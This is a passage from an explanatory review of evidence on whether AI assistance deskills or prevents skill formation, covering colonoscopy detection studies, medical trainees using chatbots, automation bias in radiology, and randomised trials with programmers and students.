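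The researchers divided the endoscopists into high detectors, whose ADR had been at least 25 per cent before CADe, and low detectors. They tracked each group's unassisted work with a cumulative sum, a running score that moves one way when an endoscopist finds an adenoma and the other way when they don't. If the score crosses a set threshold, the endoscopist is meeting an agreed standard.

In a conference report by Misawa, Kudo and colleagues (2025), *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection*, neither high nor low detectors got worse without computer-aided detection (CADe). High detectors' scores crossed the threshold for good performance, which the researchers interpreted as faster learning, while low detectors showed no significant change. Across the whole study, the adenoma detection rate was 40.5 per cent with CADe and 32.4 per cent without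 it.

This is good evidence against a large, lasting decline at that hospital, but weaker evidence that CADe improved anyone's skills. An endoscopist who was always well above the standard would eventually cross the line without improving. Endoscopists may also improve over three years for other reasons, and the study had no comparison group that never used CADe. Ordinary improvement could therefore have hidden a small decline.

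More worryingly, Henry and East noticed in the same data that the endoscopists found more invasive cancers in the rooms without CADe. They suggested that the software might be distracting endoscopists with trivial polyps. The Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East* reports 31 cancers and 79 high-grade adenomas without CADe, and 16 cancers and 72 high-grade adenomas with it. The difference in adenomas looks larger in the percentages given in the exchange (4.6 per cent without CADe and 3.0 per cent with it), apparently because they are shares of all the growths found, and CADe added many small ones. The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss. The team replied that the cancers averaged 20.6 millimetres across, so an endoscopist would hardly need software to see them, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in some way that the matching had missed. The finding is not evidence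 of deskilling, because it concerns how endoscopists perform with the software on.

In *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial published with the Japanese study, Sinonquel calls the results reassuring but warns that the research team included developers of CADe systems. The editorial also wrongly states that the fall in the Polish study occurred "especially among less experienced endoscopists". The Polish study had no inexperienced endoscopists, which Budzyń and colleagues named as a limitation, and they did not report the fall separately by length of experience.

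### Taking the software away in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at three Norwegian clinics in which 13 endoscopists worked without CADe, then with it, then without it again. Each aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies in every phase. Seven were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and six had done more than 1,000. The analysis covered 5,013 colonoscopies.

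Instead of the ADR, the researchers used the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Norway's national register already records this measure, which doesn't require a laboratory to examine the polyp.

| Endoscopists | Before CADe | With CADe | After CADe | Odds ratio, after and before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
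| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

An odds ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio below 1 means the endoscopists found polyps less often after using CADe than before. Neither group changed significantly. The inexperienced endoscopists did better while the software was on, but most of that improvement disappeared when it was off.

After allowing for differences between doctors, the inexperienced group showed almost no gain between the first phase and the last (odds ratio 1.03). Its unadjusted detection rate rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, which would mean it kept more than half of its gain. But three of the seven doctors did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase. The three with the highest starting rates did 71 per cent of the group's colonoscopies in that phase, compared with 41 per cent in the first, and this raised the group's average even where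 individual doctors hadn't improved.

The odds ratios aren't adjusted for differences between patients. The inexperienced doctors' patients in the last phase were older and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease. Both differences make polyps easier to find, so a small loss of skill could have gone unnoticed. These doctors were also still learning. Their work in the last phase came an average of 17 months after their work in the first, and ordinary progress over that time could have offset some harm from the software.

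### Comparing Poland, Japan and Norway

The Polish and Norwegian results conflict less than their headlines suggest. The Polish odds ratio, calculated in the same way as the Norwegian ones, was 0.70, with an interval from 0.55 to 0.90. The interval for experienced Norwegian endoscopists runs from 0.76 to 1.12. A true odds ratio of 0.8, for example, would fit both studies. If the true effect were the same in both countries, a difference this large between the estimates would arise by chance about one time in 13.

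The Norwegian intervals are also too wide to rule out considerable deskilling, although the trial did not detect any. For experienced endoscopists, the lower end of the interval corresponds to a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

The studies also measured different things:

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
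| Endoscopists | 19, all experienced | 53, no novices | 13, of whom 7 inexperienced |
| When they worked unassisted | On days between AI days | In rooms without CADe | After they had stopped using CADe |
| Length of follow-up | About 3 months | 3 years | Up to about 2 years |
| What counted as a find | An adenoma of any size | An adenoma of any size | Any polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Unassisted detection | Fell by 6 points | Did not fall | Did not change significantly |

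The size limit matters because CADe mostly helps endoscopists find tiny growths. In 17,604 colonoscopies analysed for *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, endoscopists with AI detected very small adenomas more often, but not advanced ones. If relying on the software makes endoscopists careless, they will probably miss mainly tiny adenomas, and the Norwegian measure would not show this. The Polish doctors' steady detection rate for advanced adenomas fits this explanation.

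Timing may matter even more. The Polish doctors were still using AI every few days when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade once doctors stop using the software. A temporary drop in detection would fit reduced effort better than lost skill. Comparing detection in the first weeks of the last phase with later weeks would test this more directly.

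This explanation doesn't account for the Japanese results, because those endoscopists also switched between CADe and unassisted work and did not get worse. They worked in a single hospital that took a strong interest in CADe, and knowing that colleagues were studying their detection rates may have kept them alert. But the Polish doctors were also in a trial, so this is at best a partial answer.

Some endoscopists may hardly have relied on the software. Barkun and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used CADe. Those early in their careers tended to respond to every box, but most of those late in their careers found the boxes distracting and stopped using the software. Experienced Norwegian endoscopists found no more polyps with CADe than without it, so they may have paid it little attention. Doctors who ignore the software can't become dependent on it, so an average that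 includes them could hide a real effect on those who trust it.

The studies are not fully independent, because Yuichi Mori, of the University of Oslo and Showa University, co-authored the Polish and Norwegian papers and the conference report on the Japanese study. He was also corresponding author of the European curriculum for using AI in endoscopy (Mori, 2025). Mori has declared consultancy fees from Olympus, which makes the systems used in Poland and Japan. But he co-authored one report of a decline and two of no decline, so shared authorship can't easily explain the disagreement.

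The studies suggest that experienced endoscopists who use AI on some days may find fewer small adenomas on the days they work without it. They do not show that the loss lasts, or that it causes doctors to miss more cancers or advanced adenomas, but a lasting loss of a few percentage points remains possible. Budzyń and colleagues recommend randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work with and without AI in a random order. ACCEPT, the larger trial from which the Polish data came, was still running in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*.

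The Polish, Japanese and Norwegian studies all directly measured unassisted work after exposure to AI, and only the Polish study found a decline. Some reviews give it too much weight by treating it as the only direct evidence. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched the literature in July and August 2026, after all three studies had been published, but relied on the Polish study alone for the effect of AI on unassisted colonoscopy. The Japanese paper had appeared online on 19 July 2025, more than three weeks before the Polish one. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* gives a fairer account, citing both the fall in Poland and the lack of change in Norway and calling the evidence inconsistent.

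### Endoscopists who trained with CADe

None of these three studies included complete beginners, who would be most at risk of never-skilling. Orzeszko and colleagues in Kraków compared six endoscopists at the start of their careers. Three had trained with CADe and three without it, and all had to do at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each endoscopist did without CADe after training.

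Those who had trained with CADe had an ADR of 35.5 per cent, compared with 30.3 per cent for the others. They also found sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to overlook, in 12.5 per cent of patients, compared with 7.1 per cent. They spent about a minute longer on inspection, although these times were missing for 38 per cent of patients. The researchers suggest that frequent alerts during training got them into the habit of looking carefully. Levartovsky and Kopylov feared the opposite, that trainees would learn to look for the boxes instead of the polyps.

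Six doctors are too few to establish that CADe improves training. The confidence interval for the difference in ADR, 2.9 to 7.6 points, is based on the 6,000 patients and largely doesn't account for there being only three doctors in each group. One unusually careful doctor could account for much of the difference, and the trainees were not randomly assigned to the two kinds of training. Still, the three who trained with CADe could clearly find adenomas without it, at a rate well above the 25 per cent minimum. They had also done hundreds of colonoscopies under supervision, steering the camera and judging each box themselves, so the software had never done the whole task for them.

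## Medical students and junior doctors who learn with AI

The software that the Kraków trainees used could only draw boxes around possible polyps. A chatbot can take a patient's symptoms, list and rank the possible diagnoses, and suggest tests, which is much of the reasoning that medical students are supposed to be learning.

### How doctors learn to diagnose

A doctor who meets a new patient asks questions, examines the patient and draws up a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. The doctor then looks for findings that would distinguish between these conditions. Experienced doctors often recognise a condition almost at once and switch to slower, step-by-step reasoning when something doesn't fit.

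Fast recognition depends on illness scripts, the organised mental pictures of diseases described earlier. People can hold only about four items in working memory, according to research that Sánchez cites. A student who treats every symptom as a separate item soon exceeds that limit. A good script lets a doctor treat a dozen findings as one familiar pattern.

Trainees learn the outline of an illness script from textbooks and fill it in by working on cases. They commit to a list of possible diagnoses before they know the answer, a senior doctor questions it, and the test results show them which guesses were wrong. El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026), in *Deskilling dilemma*, argue that trainees who miss this cycle early see too few common conditions to develop pattern recognition. A course in clear thinking is unlikely to make up for this. Sánchez reports that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic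 failures about as much as biased thinking does, and that training aimed only at the biases has had inconsistent results.

Chest pain shows why the list matters. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) cites a study of more than 42 million US emergency department visits for chest pain. Only 5.1 per cent ended in a diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks. More than half of the visits had causes outside the heart.

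In an invented case, a 45-year-old woman has a sharp chest pain that gets worse when she breathes in. A student working alone suspects pneumonia, or perhaps a strained muscle. The supervising doctor asks whether the patient has been immobile lately. She had knee surgery two weeks ago and one of her calves is swollen, and a scan finds a blood clot in her lung. Having thought hard about the case and been wrong, the student will probably ask the next patient with this kind of pain about recent surgery.

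Now suppose the student types the symptoms into a chatbot first. It puts a clot near the top of the list and recommends asking about surgery and swollen legs. The student asks, orders the scan and gets the diagnosis right sooner, which is better for the patient. But the student hasn't searched their memory, discovered that a clot was missing from their own list, or worked out which question would distinguish a clot from pneumonia. BMJ describes this as a shift "from building explanations to supervising outputs".

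The student still gets some practice from examining the patient and seeing the scan. A student who asks the chatbot why a clot was likely, and thinks about the reply, may remember the explanation for years. One who copies the chatbot's list into the notes will probably learn much less, although a supervisor could not tell the two students apart from their notes.

### How many trainees use chatbots, and how worried they are

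Sketchy, a company that sells study materials to medical students, cites a 2026 study by Tan and others in which all the medical, nursing and emergency medicine students used AI chatbots. Forty per cent said their main concern about their own habits was thinking less. One study can't show that all students use chatbots, but those who don't are probably becoming rare.

American Medical Association surveys found that 38 per cent of practising US doctors used some kind of AI at work in 2023 and 66 per cent in 2024. The share is probably higher now. Much of this use was for paperwork, and only about one doctor in eight used AI to help with diagnosis in 2024.

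Few trainees learned to use AI tools from a teacher. General practice trainees in Germany, interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, had mostly taught themselves by trying different models and talking to colleagues. Quinn cites a survey of dental students and dentists in which 3 per cent named university as their main source of knowledge about AI and 65 per cent named social media.

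In a US survey reported in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), 77 per cent of physicians and 70 per cent of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. The survey measured opinion, and some respondents may have been reacting to news about the Polish colonoscopy study. Tanner reports that Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, told a conference that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable", though people can be uncomfortable without a tool and still do the job well.

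Teachers tend to worry more about their students than about themselves. Rachael Bedard, a physician, writes in The Straits Times' *AI made me a better doctor. It may be making doctors-in-training worse* (2026) that she uses AI in her practice all the time. She is confident that she has mastered what doctors do but less confident that she can keep up with changing medical facts, which AI helps her with. Her students and residents have not yet mastered what doctors do. University of Missouri researchers gave a similar warning in a BMJ Evidence-Based Medicine editorial, described in ICT&health's *Experts warn* (2025). They were most concerned about students and junior clinicians who are still developing basic clinical judgement.

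### Ke and colleagues on false proficiency

According to OnlineMedEd, a company that sells medical courses, Ke and colleagues consider never-skilling the most dangerous of the three skill failures. Their main reason is false proficiency, which means that a trainee may be competent only while AI is available.

False proficiency is hard to detect in a trainee, who has no earlier record for comparison and no memory of finding the task easier, as a specialist who is losing a skill may have. Supervisors also judge trainees largely by their notes and case presentations, which chatbots help to write. Quinn holds medical and dental schools responsible, because a school that promotes students based on AI-dependent work may be producing graduates who never acquired the skill.

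Besides "desirable difficulties", Ke and colleagues draw on research into cognitive load, the demands a task makes on working memory. Work on desirable difficulties favours making learners attempt an answer before they see one, but work on cognitive load has found that beginners often learn more from studying worked solutions than from struggling with problems alone. This advantage shrinks or reverses as they improve, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. Greengrass explains that guidance supports learners who lack a mental framework for the material, and may get in their way once they have one.

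A chatbot that explains its diagnosis provides something like a worked solution, so it could help a first-year student. The theory predicts harm mainly for students who take the answer and skip the explanation, and for those who keep reading solutions after they should have started solving cases themselves. It doesn't predict how many students will do either.

Developments Today notes that Ke and colleagues do not claim direct evidence of widespread never-skilling in medical education. In *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, Monnerat calls their account "a risk model and research agenda, not a proven phenomenon".

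### Better scores with the AI switched on

Trainees can diagnose much more accurately with AI than without it. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which 68 medical students worked on three written cases of joint and immune disease. Those who could use ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary resources ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for those with ordinary resources alone. The students with ChatGPT-4o also did better than the chatbot alone, so they were not simply copying its answers.

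The title's claim that chatbots "enhance diagnostic reasoning" goes further than the results. The researchers measured every outcome on the same three cases, which the students solved with the chatbot available. To show that the students' reasoning had improved, the researchers would have had to test them on new cases without the chatbot.

*Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists' Diagnostic Performance* illustrates how false proficiency could arise. Radiology residents diagnosed brain tumours alone and then again after reading a chatbot's suggestions. The share of cases in which the right diagnosis was among their top three rose from 62.5 to 81.1 per cent. Fully qualified radiologists working without AI scored 80.7 per cent, so an examiner who saw only the final lists of diagnoses could not have told the two groups apart.

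These residents may still have learned something. They committed to an answer before seeing the chatbot's, which the student with the chest-pain patient did not do, and then got immediate feedback. But the reported gain does not show whether the residents would diagnose the next tumour better on their own.

AI has helped qualified doctors less consistently. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors, some of them residents, worked through complex written cases. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Sánchez calls this the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning, but *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly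 improved doctors' work on patient-care tasks.

Doctors in the first trial would have scored higher if they had submitted GPT-4's answers unchanged. They may have asked it poor questions, or rejected good suggestions that contradicted their first impression, though the researchers did not test either explanation. These doctors apparently relied on GPT-4 too little, which complicates the usual worry about over-reliance. A doctor who can't tell good advice from bad may rely on it too much or too little. Written cases also overstate how well GPT-4 would do in practice, because somebody has already questioned the patient and recorded the relevant findings.

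### What happens when the advice is wrong

The best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw a suggested rating for each, which they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had in fact prepared the suggestions themselves. The first 10 were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

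| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, and differed clearly only when the suggestions were wrong. Real software is wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, which would make the differences even harder to see. If the suggestions had been wrong only 5 per cent of the time, and the radiologists had responded in the same way, the inexperienced would have averaged about 77 per cent accuracy and the very experienced about 80 per cent.

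The experiment shows that experience gives some protection, but not why. Experienced radiologists may have seen more in the images, or they may have been less inclined to trust a new product. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the results don't show how well anyone would have done without one. The ratings also had no consequences for patients, so the radiologists may have been less careful than usual.

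Several other experiments had similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy below its starting level. It also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often than others do. Sketchy describes a randomised trial by Teng and others in which misleading AI explanations nearly halved medical students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones gave no measurable benefit. The lack of benefit contrasts sharply with the rheumatology trial, so how much a chatbot helps students probably depends on the cases and on how it presents its advice.

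Teaching doctors about AI does not fully protect them from its errors. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either a chatbot's unaltered advice or advice with serious errors inserted in three of six written cases. The physicians could choose whether to consult it. Those who received the faulty advice reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unclear how much the course reduced the harm, if at all.

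In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice misled doctors about as much when researchers attributed it to a human expert as when they attributed it to an AI system. Trainees have always picked up their supervisors' mistakes, but a widely used chatbot could pass the same mistake to trainees in thousands of hospitals, where nobody would find it odd that their colleagues agreed with them.

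All of these experiments measured automation bias. To detect mis-skilling, researchers have to remove the advice and see whether the errors continue. Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute did this in *Humans Inherit Artificial Intelligence Biases* (2023). Volunteers classified tissue images for an invented disease, some with help from a system that consistently made the same kind of mistake. Those who had been helped kept making that mistake after the help stopped. The volunteers were not doctors and the task was artificial, so the experiment gives a reason to look for mis-skilling in hospitals but no estimate of how common it is there.

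The quality of a chatbot's teaching also matters. Sánchez reports that when GPT-4 wrote illness scripts for 184 diseases, clinical experts judged 56 per cent of them good enough for teaching and 16 per cent inadequate. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models are much stronger. Better models will expose students to fewer errors but also give them less reason to check, which could make never-skilling more likely even as mis-skilling becomes rarer.

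### Radiology residents and breast screening

Supporters of AI in training often cite a 2025 study of radiology residents by Savardi and colleagues. Eight residents scored the severity of lung disease on 150 chest X-rays without AI, with AI if they asked for it, and with AI always shown. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* (Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues, 2026) reports that residents using the AI made significantly fewer scoring errors, that agreement between them was 22 per cent higher, and that they stayed alert to the software's mistakes. The paper presents these results as evidence that AI can "upskill" trainees.

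The residents made these gains while using the software, so the gains don't show that they became better at scoring X-rays alone. Higher agreement is particularly hard to interpret, because eight people who start from the same suggested score will tend to agree even if none has learned anything. The finding that residents noticed errors is more encouraging, because doing so required some skill of their own. But they were already partway through their training and may have acquired that skill before they used the software.

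A large trial in breast screening shows even more clearly that AI can improve care without telling us about the skill of the people who use it. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this or to an alternative in which software estimated each woman's risk. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms and two read those with the highest risk scores, with the software marking suspicious areas. Sánchez summarises the results:

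| Outcome | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also did 44 per cent fewer readings. The difference in cancers found between screenings may be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that screening with AI was no worse. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm. Even so, this is strong evidence that the programme worked better with AI.

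The trial's three main analyses compared two ways of running a screening programme. None measured how well radiologists read mammograms without the software before and after the trial, so the results can't tell us whether their own skill improved, stayed the same or declined. Radiologists would get less practice if a service used the reduction in workload to give each of them fewer mammograms to read, but it could instead employ fewer radiologists or give them other work.

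In a much smaller study, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71 per cent without prompts to 39 per cent with them, according to Sánchez. A programme can have such losses and still find more cancers overall, as long as the software catches more than the readers miss. The losses are a matter of attention, since the same readers detected more of those cancers when working alone. A young radiologist who had always worked with prompts might never have developed that ability.

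### More cases and faster feedback

Students see only the patients who turn up during their placements, so they may qualify without having seen an important but uncommon disease. Nan Liu of Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore, who led the team behind the never-skilling article, told Cottingham that AI can offer students "far more cases and knowledge" than any single hospital or medical school. It can also adapt to each student's level and give instant feedback, whereas a senior doctor on a busy ward may not comment on a trainee's reasoning until hours later, if at all.

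These benefits are greatest when the AI does something other than the student's task. *Effect of Large Language Model–Powered Virtual Standardized Patients on History-Taking* describes a chatbot that plays the patient. The student has to decide what to ask and can practise far more often than a school could afford with actors. Andy Qiao, a medical student at New York University, told Cottingham that practising psychiatric interviews with AI had made him less anxious before he met real patients. In the earlier model, a simulated patient raises *p*, the amount of useful practice, while a chatbot that writes the differential diagnosis probably lowers it, even if both use the same language model.

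Oettl and colleagues add that AI can take over paperwork and leave doctors more time for patients and difficult decisions. Their evidence for this is modest. In a trial with 238 doctors, one program that drafts notes from recorded consultations cut note-writing time by 9.5 per cent, and another made no significant difference. They also argue that doctors keep learning whenever they confirm or override a suggestion, though this depends on doctors thinking about the suggestion first. Despite their optimism, they regard never-skilling as a greater long-term threat to medical education than deskilling.

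### Tests after the AI is gone

The best test of Ke and colleagues' argument would be a trial that randomly assigns trainees to learn diagnosis with or without a chatbot for some months, then tests everyone on new cases without one. Nobody seems to have published such a trial. The closest studies are small or answer a slightly different question.

*Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students* describes a pilot in which 44 second-year students prepared one case with a chatbot designed for their course and another without it. Teachers rated both their written preparation and their contributions to group discussion clearly higher when they had used the chatbot. Scores on a later test of what they remembered did not differ significantly. The pilot therefore does not show that students learned more or less with the chatbot, and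 it was small enough that it could miss a moderate effect in either direction. Sixteen of the 26 students who commented said that preparing with the chatbot took longer.

The trial in *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training* compared three ways for 45 first-year residents to study for an hour a day. One group used textbooks and medical websites, and another used only ChatGPT-4o. The third group, which did best, used ChatGPT-4o but replaced one session a week with a tutorial in which a senior doctor helped them evaluate and correct its answers. No group had a weekly tutorial without AI, so the teaching may explain most of the third group's advantage.

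Quinn cites a systematic review of AI that helps dental students find tooth decay on X-rays. The software improved detection in some studies, but the review found little evidence of lasting gains in learning. The pattern is similar for colonoscopy. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combined randomised trials and found that none had tested the trainees afterwards without the software. The small comparison in Kraków did test its trainees without the software, with encouraging results, but they were never given a finished diagnosis that they could simply accept.

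A proper trial is also becoming harder to run. If nearly every student already uses chatbots, researchers will struggle to find a comparison group that doesn't, and students asked to abstain may still use them at home. Schools that kept their old supervised examinations and the scores could instead compare current students with those who graduated before 2023. This comparison would be weaker because the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted the training of many of those earlier students.

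## Experiments on programmers and students who learn with chatbots

Researchers have randomly assigned AI help to programmers, school students and adults recruited online, then tested everyone without it. Because the assignment was random, a difference between the groups probably comes from the help and not from the kind of person who chooses to use it. Medical education still lacks trials of this kind.

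### Learning a programming library in 35 minutes

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software engineers, most of them junior, to learn Trio. Trio is a library (a collection of ready-made code) for the programming language Python that lets a program work on one job while it waits for another, such as a download, to finish. All the engineers had used Python at least weekly for more than a year, but none was familiar with Trio.

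After a ten-minute warm-up, participants had 35 minutes to write two features using the Trio library. Everyone had starter code and a short explanation of the ideas, and could search the web. Half also had an AI assistant that could see their code and would write a correct solution on request. The researchers told both groups that a quiz would follow, but encouraged them to work as quickly as possible. Nobody could use AI in the quiz, which mostly tested whether participants could find bugs, read code and understand the concepts behind Trio.

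The engineers who had used AI averaged 50 per cent, and the others averaged 67 per cent. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, which is fairly large, and was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). Anthropic's own account of the trial, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), describes the AI group's score as "17% lower", but the gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be due to chance.

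The gap was widest on debugging questions. Engineers without AI had made more errors during the task, including errors involving Trio itself, and had to fix them. The researchers think that making and fixing these errors is probably how the engineers learned to debug.

None of the engineers knew Trio before the trial, so they had no skill with it to lose. The trial shows never-skilling rather than deskilling, but on a very small scale, because an engineer who learned little in those 35 minutes could still learn Trio the following week.

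### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the engineers' screens and sorted those with AI into six groups:

| Pattern | What the engineers did | Number | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Code with explanations | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
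| Conceptual questions | Asked only about ideas and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Delegation | Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Growing reliance | Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| AI debugging | Repeatedly asked the AI to check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The engineers in the top three rows averaged about 69 per cent, almost the same as those without AI. Asking for explanations seems to have preserved learning without adding much to it. The score of 86 per cent is an exception, but it comes from only two people. They had let the AI write their code, as the delegators had, and differed mainly in asking about it afterwards.

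The engineers chose how to use the assistant, so the table can't show that one pattern of use causes better learning than another. Someone curious about how a library works may ask more conceptual questions and might have scored well anyway. A stronger test would randomly assign people to different kinds of help, roughly as a trial in a Turkish high school did.

### Mathematics practice in a Turkish high school

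*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes in autumn 2023. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15 per cent of the term's mathematics. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic from earlier in the course, then the students worked on practice problems and sat an exam without notes or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades.

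The classes differed only in the help available during practice. Some had only their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, a plain chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints and withhold answers. It also had the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the textbook group's average scores and the estimated differences for the other two, which together come to:

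| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Students who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 5.4 points lower in the exam than those who had only a textbook (95 per cent confidence interval about 1 to 10 points). That gap is 17 per cent of the textbook group's score, or about 0.2 standard deviations. Students who had practised with the hint-giving tutor scored almost the same in the exam as the textbook group, although the tutor had more than doubled scores in practice.

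This again looks like never-skilling rather than deskilling. The students had met the topics before, but an hour with a chatbot is unlikely to have made them forget any mathematics. More likely, they gained less from the practice than their classmates did. The exam came at the end of the same session, so it can't show whether they caught up later in the term.

GPT-4 was also weak at maths by today's standards. When the researchers sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each practice problem, it was right 51 per cent of the time. The students might therefore have learned its mistakes, which would be mis-skilling. Bastani and colleagues think it more likely that students used the chatbot as a "crutch" and didn't work through the problems. Their evidence is that the chatbot's reasoning errors on a practice problem did not clearly predict worse results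 on the matching exam problem.

That explanation is plausible but not settled. The same analysis estimates that the plain chatbot would have lowered exam scores by 3.5 points even if it had made no errors, but the standard error is 2.7 points, so the true figure could be zero. The GPT Tutor results don't settle it either, because that version both withheld answers and avoided mistakes. A third version that gave correct answers on request would have separated the effects of these two differences.

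The students did not notice the problem. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor believed they had done significantly better in the exam than they would have without it. Both chatbots narrowed the gap between strong and weak students during practice, but the gap returned to its usual size in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores could have mistaken the students' performance with the chatbots for real progress.

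### Giving up once the chatbot is gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials with 1,222 adults in the United States, recruited through an online research site. These participants already had the skill being tested. In two of the trials, they worked through fraction problems that began at the level of 5/6 − 1/3 and became harder. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could just type "answer?" and copy the reply.

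After 11 or 12 problems, the chatbot disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to do alone. They could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers. The third trial used the same design, but with reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college admission test. Each trial took about 15 minutes.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Effect size | Skipped (after AI, never had AI) |
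|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions 1 | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20%, 11% |
| Fractions 2 | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10%, 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8%, 1% |

The effect sizes are in standard deviations and refer to the problems solved. The first trial's effect size is probably too large. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the chatbot could pass that test by copying its answers. In all, they excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the group without AI lost far more of its weakest members. Liu and colleagues recognised this and began the second trial with a short test that everyone took without AI. The exclusions were then about equal, the effect was less than half as large, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

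Lower motivation is a better explanation than deskilling in the usual sense, because ten minutes with a chatbot can't plausibly have made adults forget how to subtract fractions. The skipped problems are the most direct sign of lower motivation. Liu and colleagues suggest that the same work feels like more effort after people have gotten answers in seconds.

But even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would explain only about half of the gap in each trial. The rest comes from wrong answers. Some participants may have tried less hard without giving up. The comparison group had also just done a dozen problems by hand, and people who haven't multiplied fractions since school probably improve with a little practice.

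In the second trial, 61 per cent of those with the chatbot said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had used it for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had it. These groups had done about equally well in the opening test, but that test had only three easy problems, and people again chose how to use the chatbot.

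### Repeat experiments and null results

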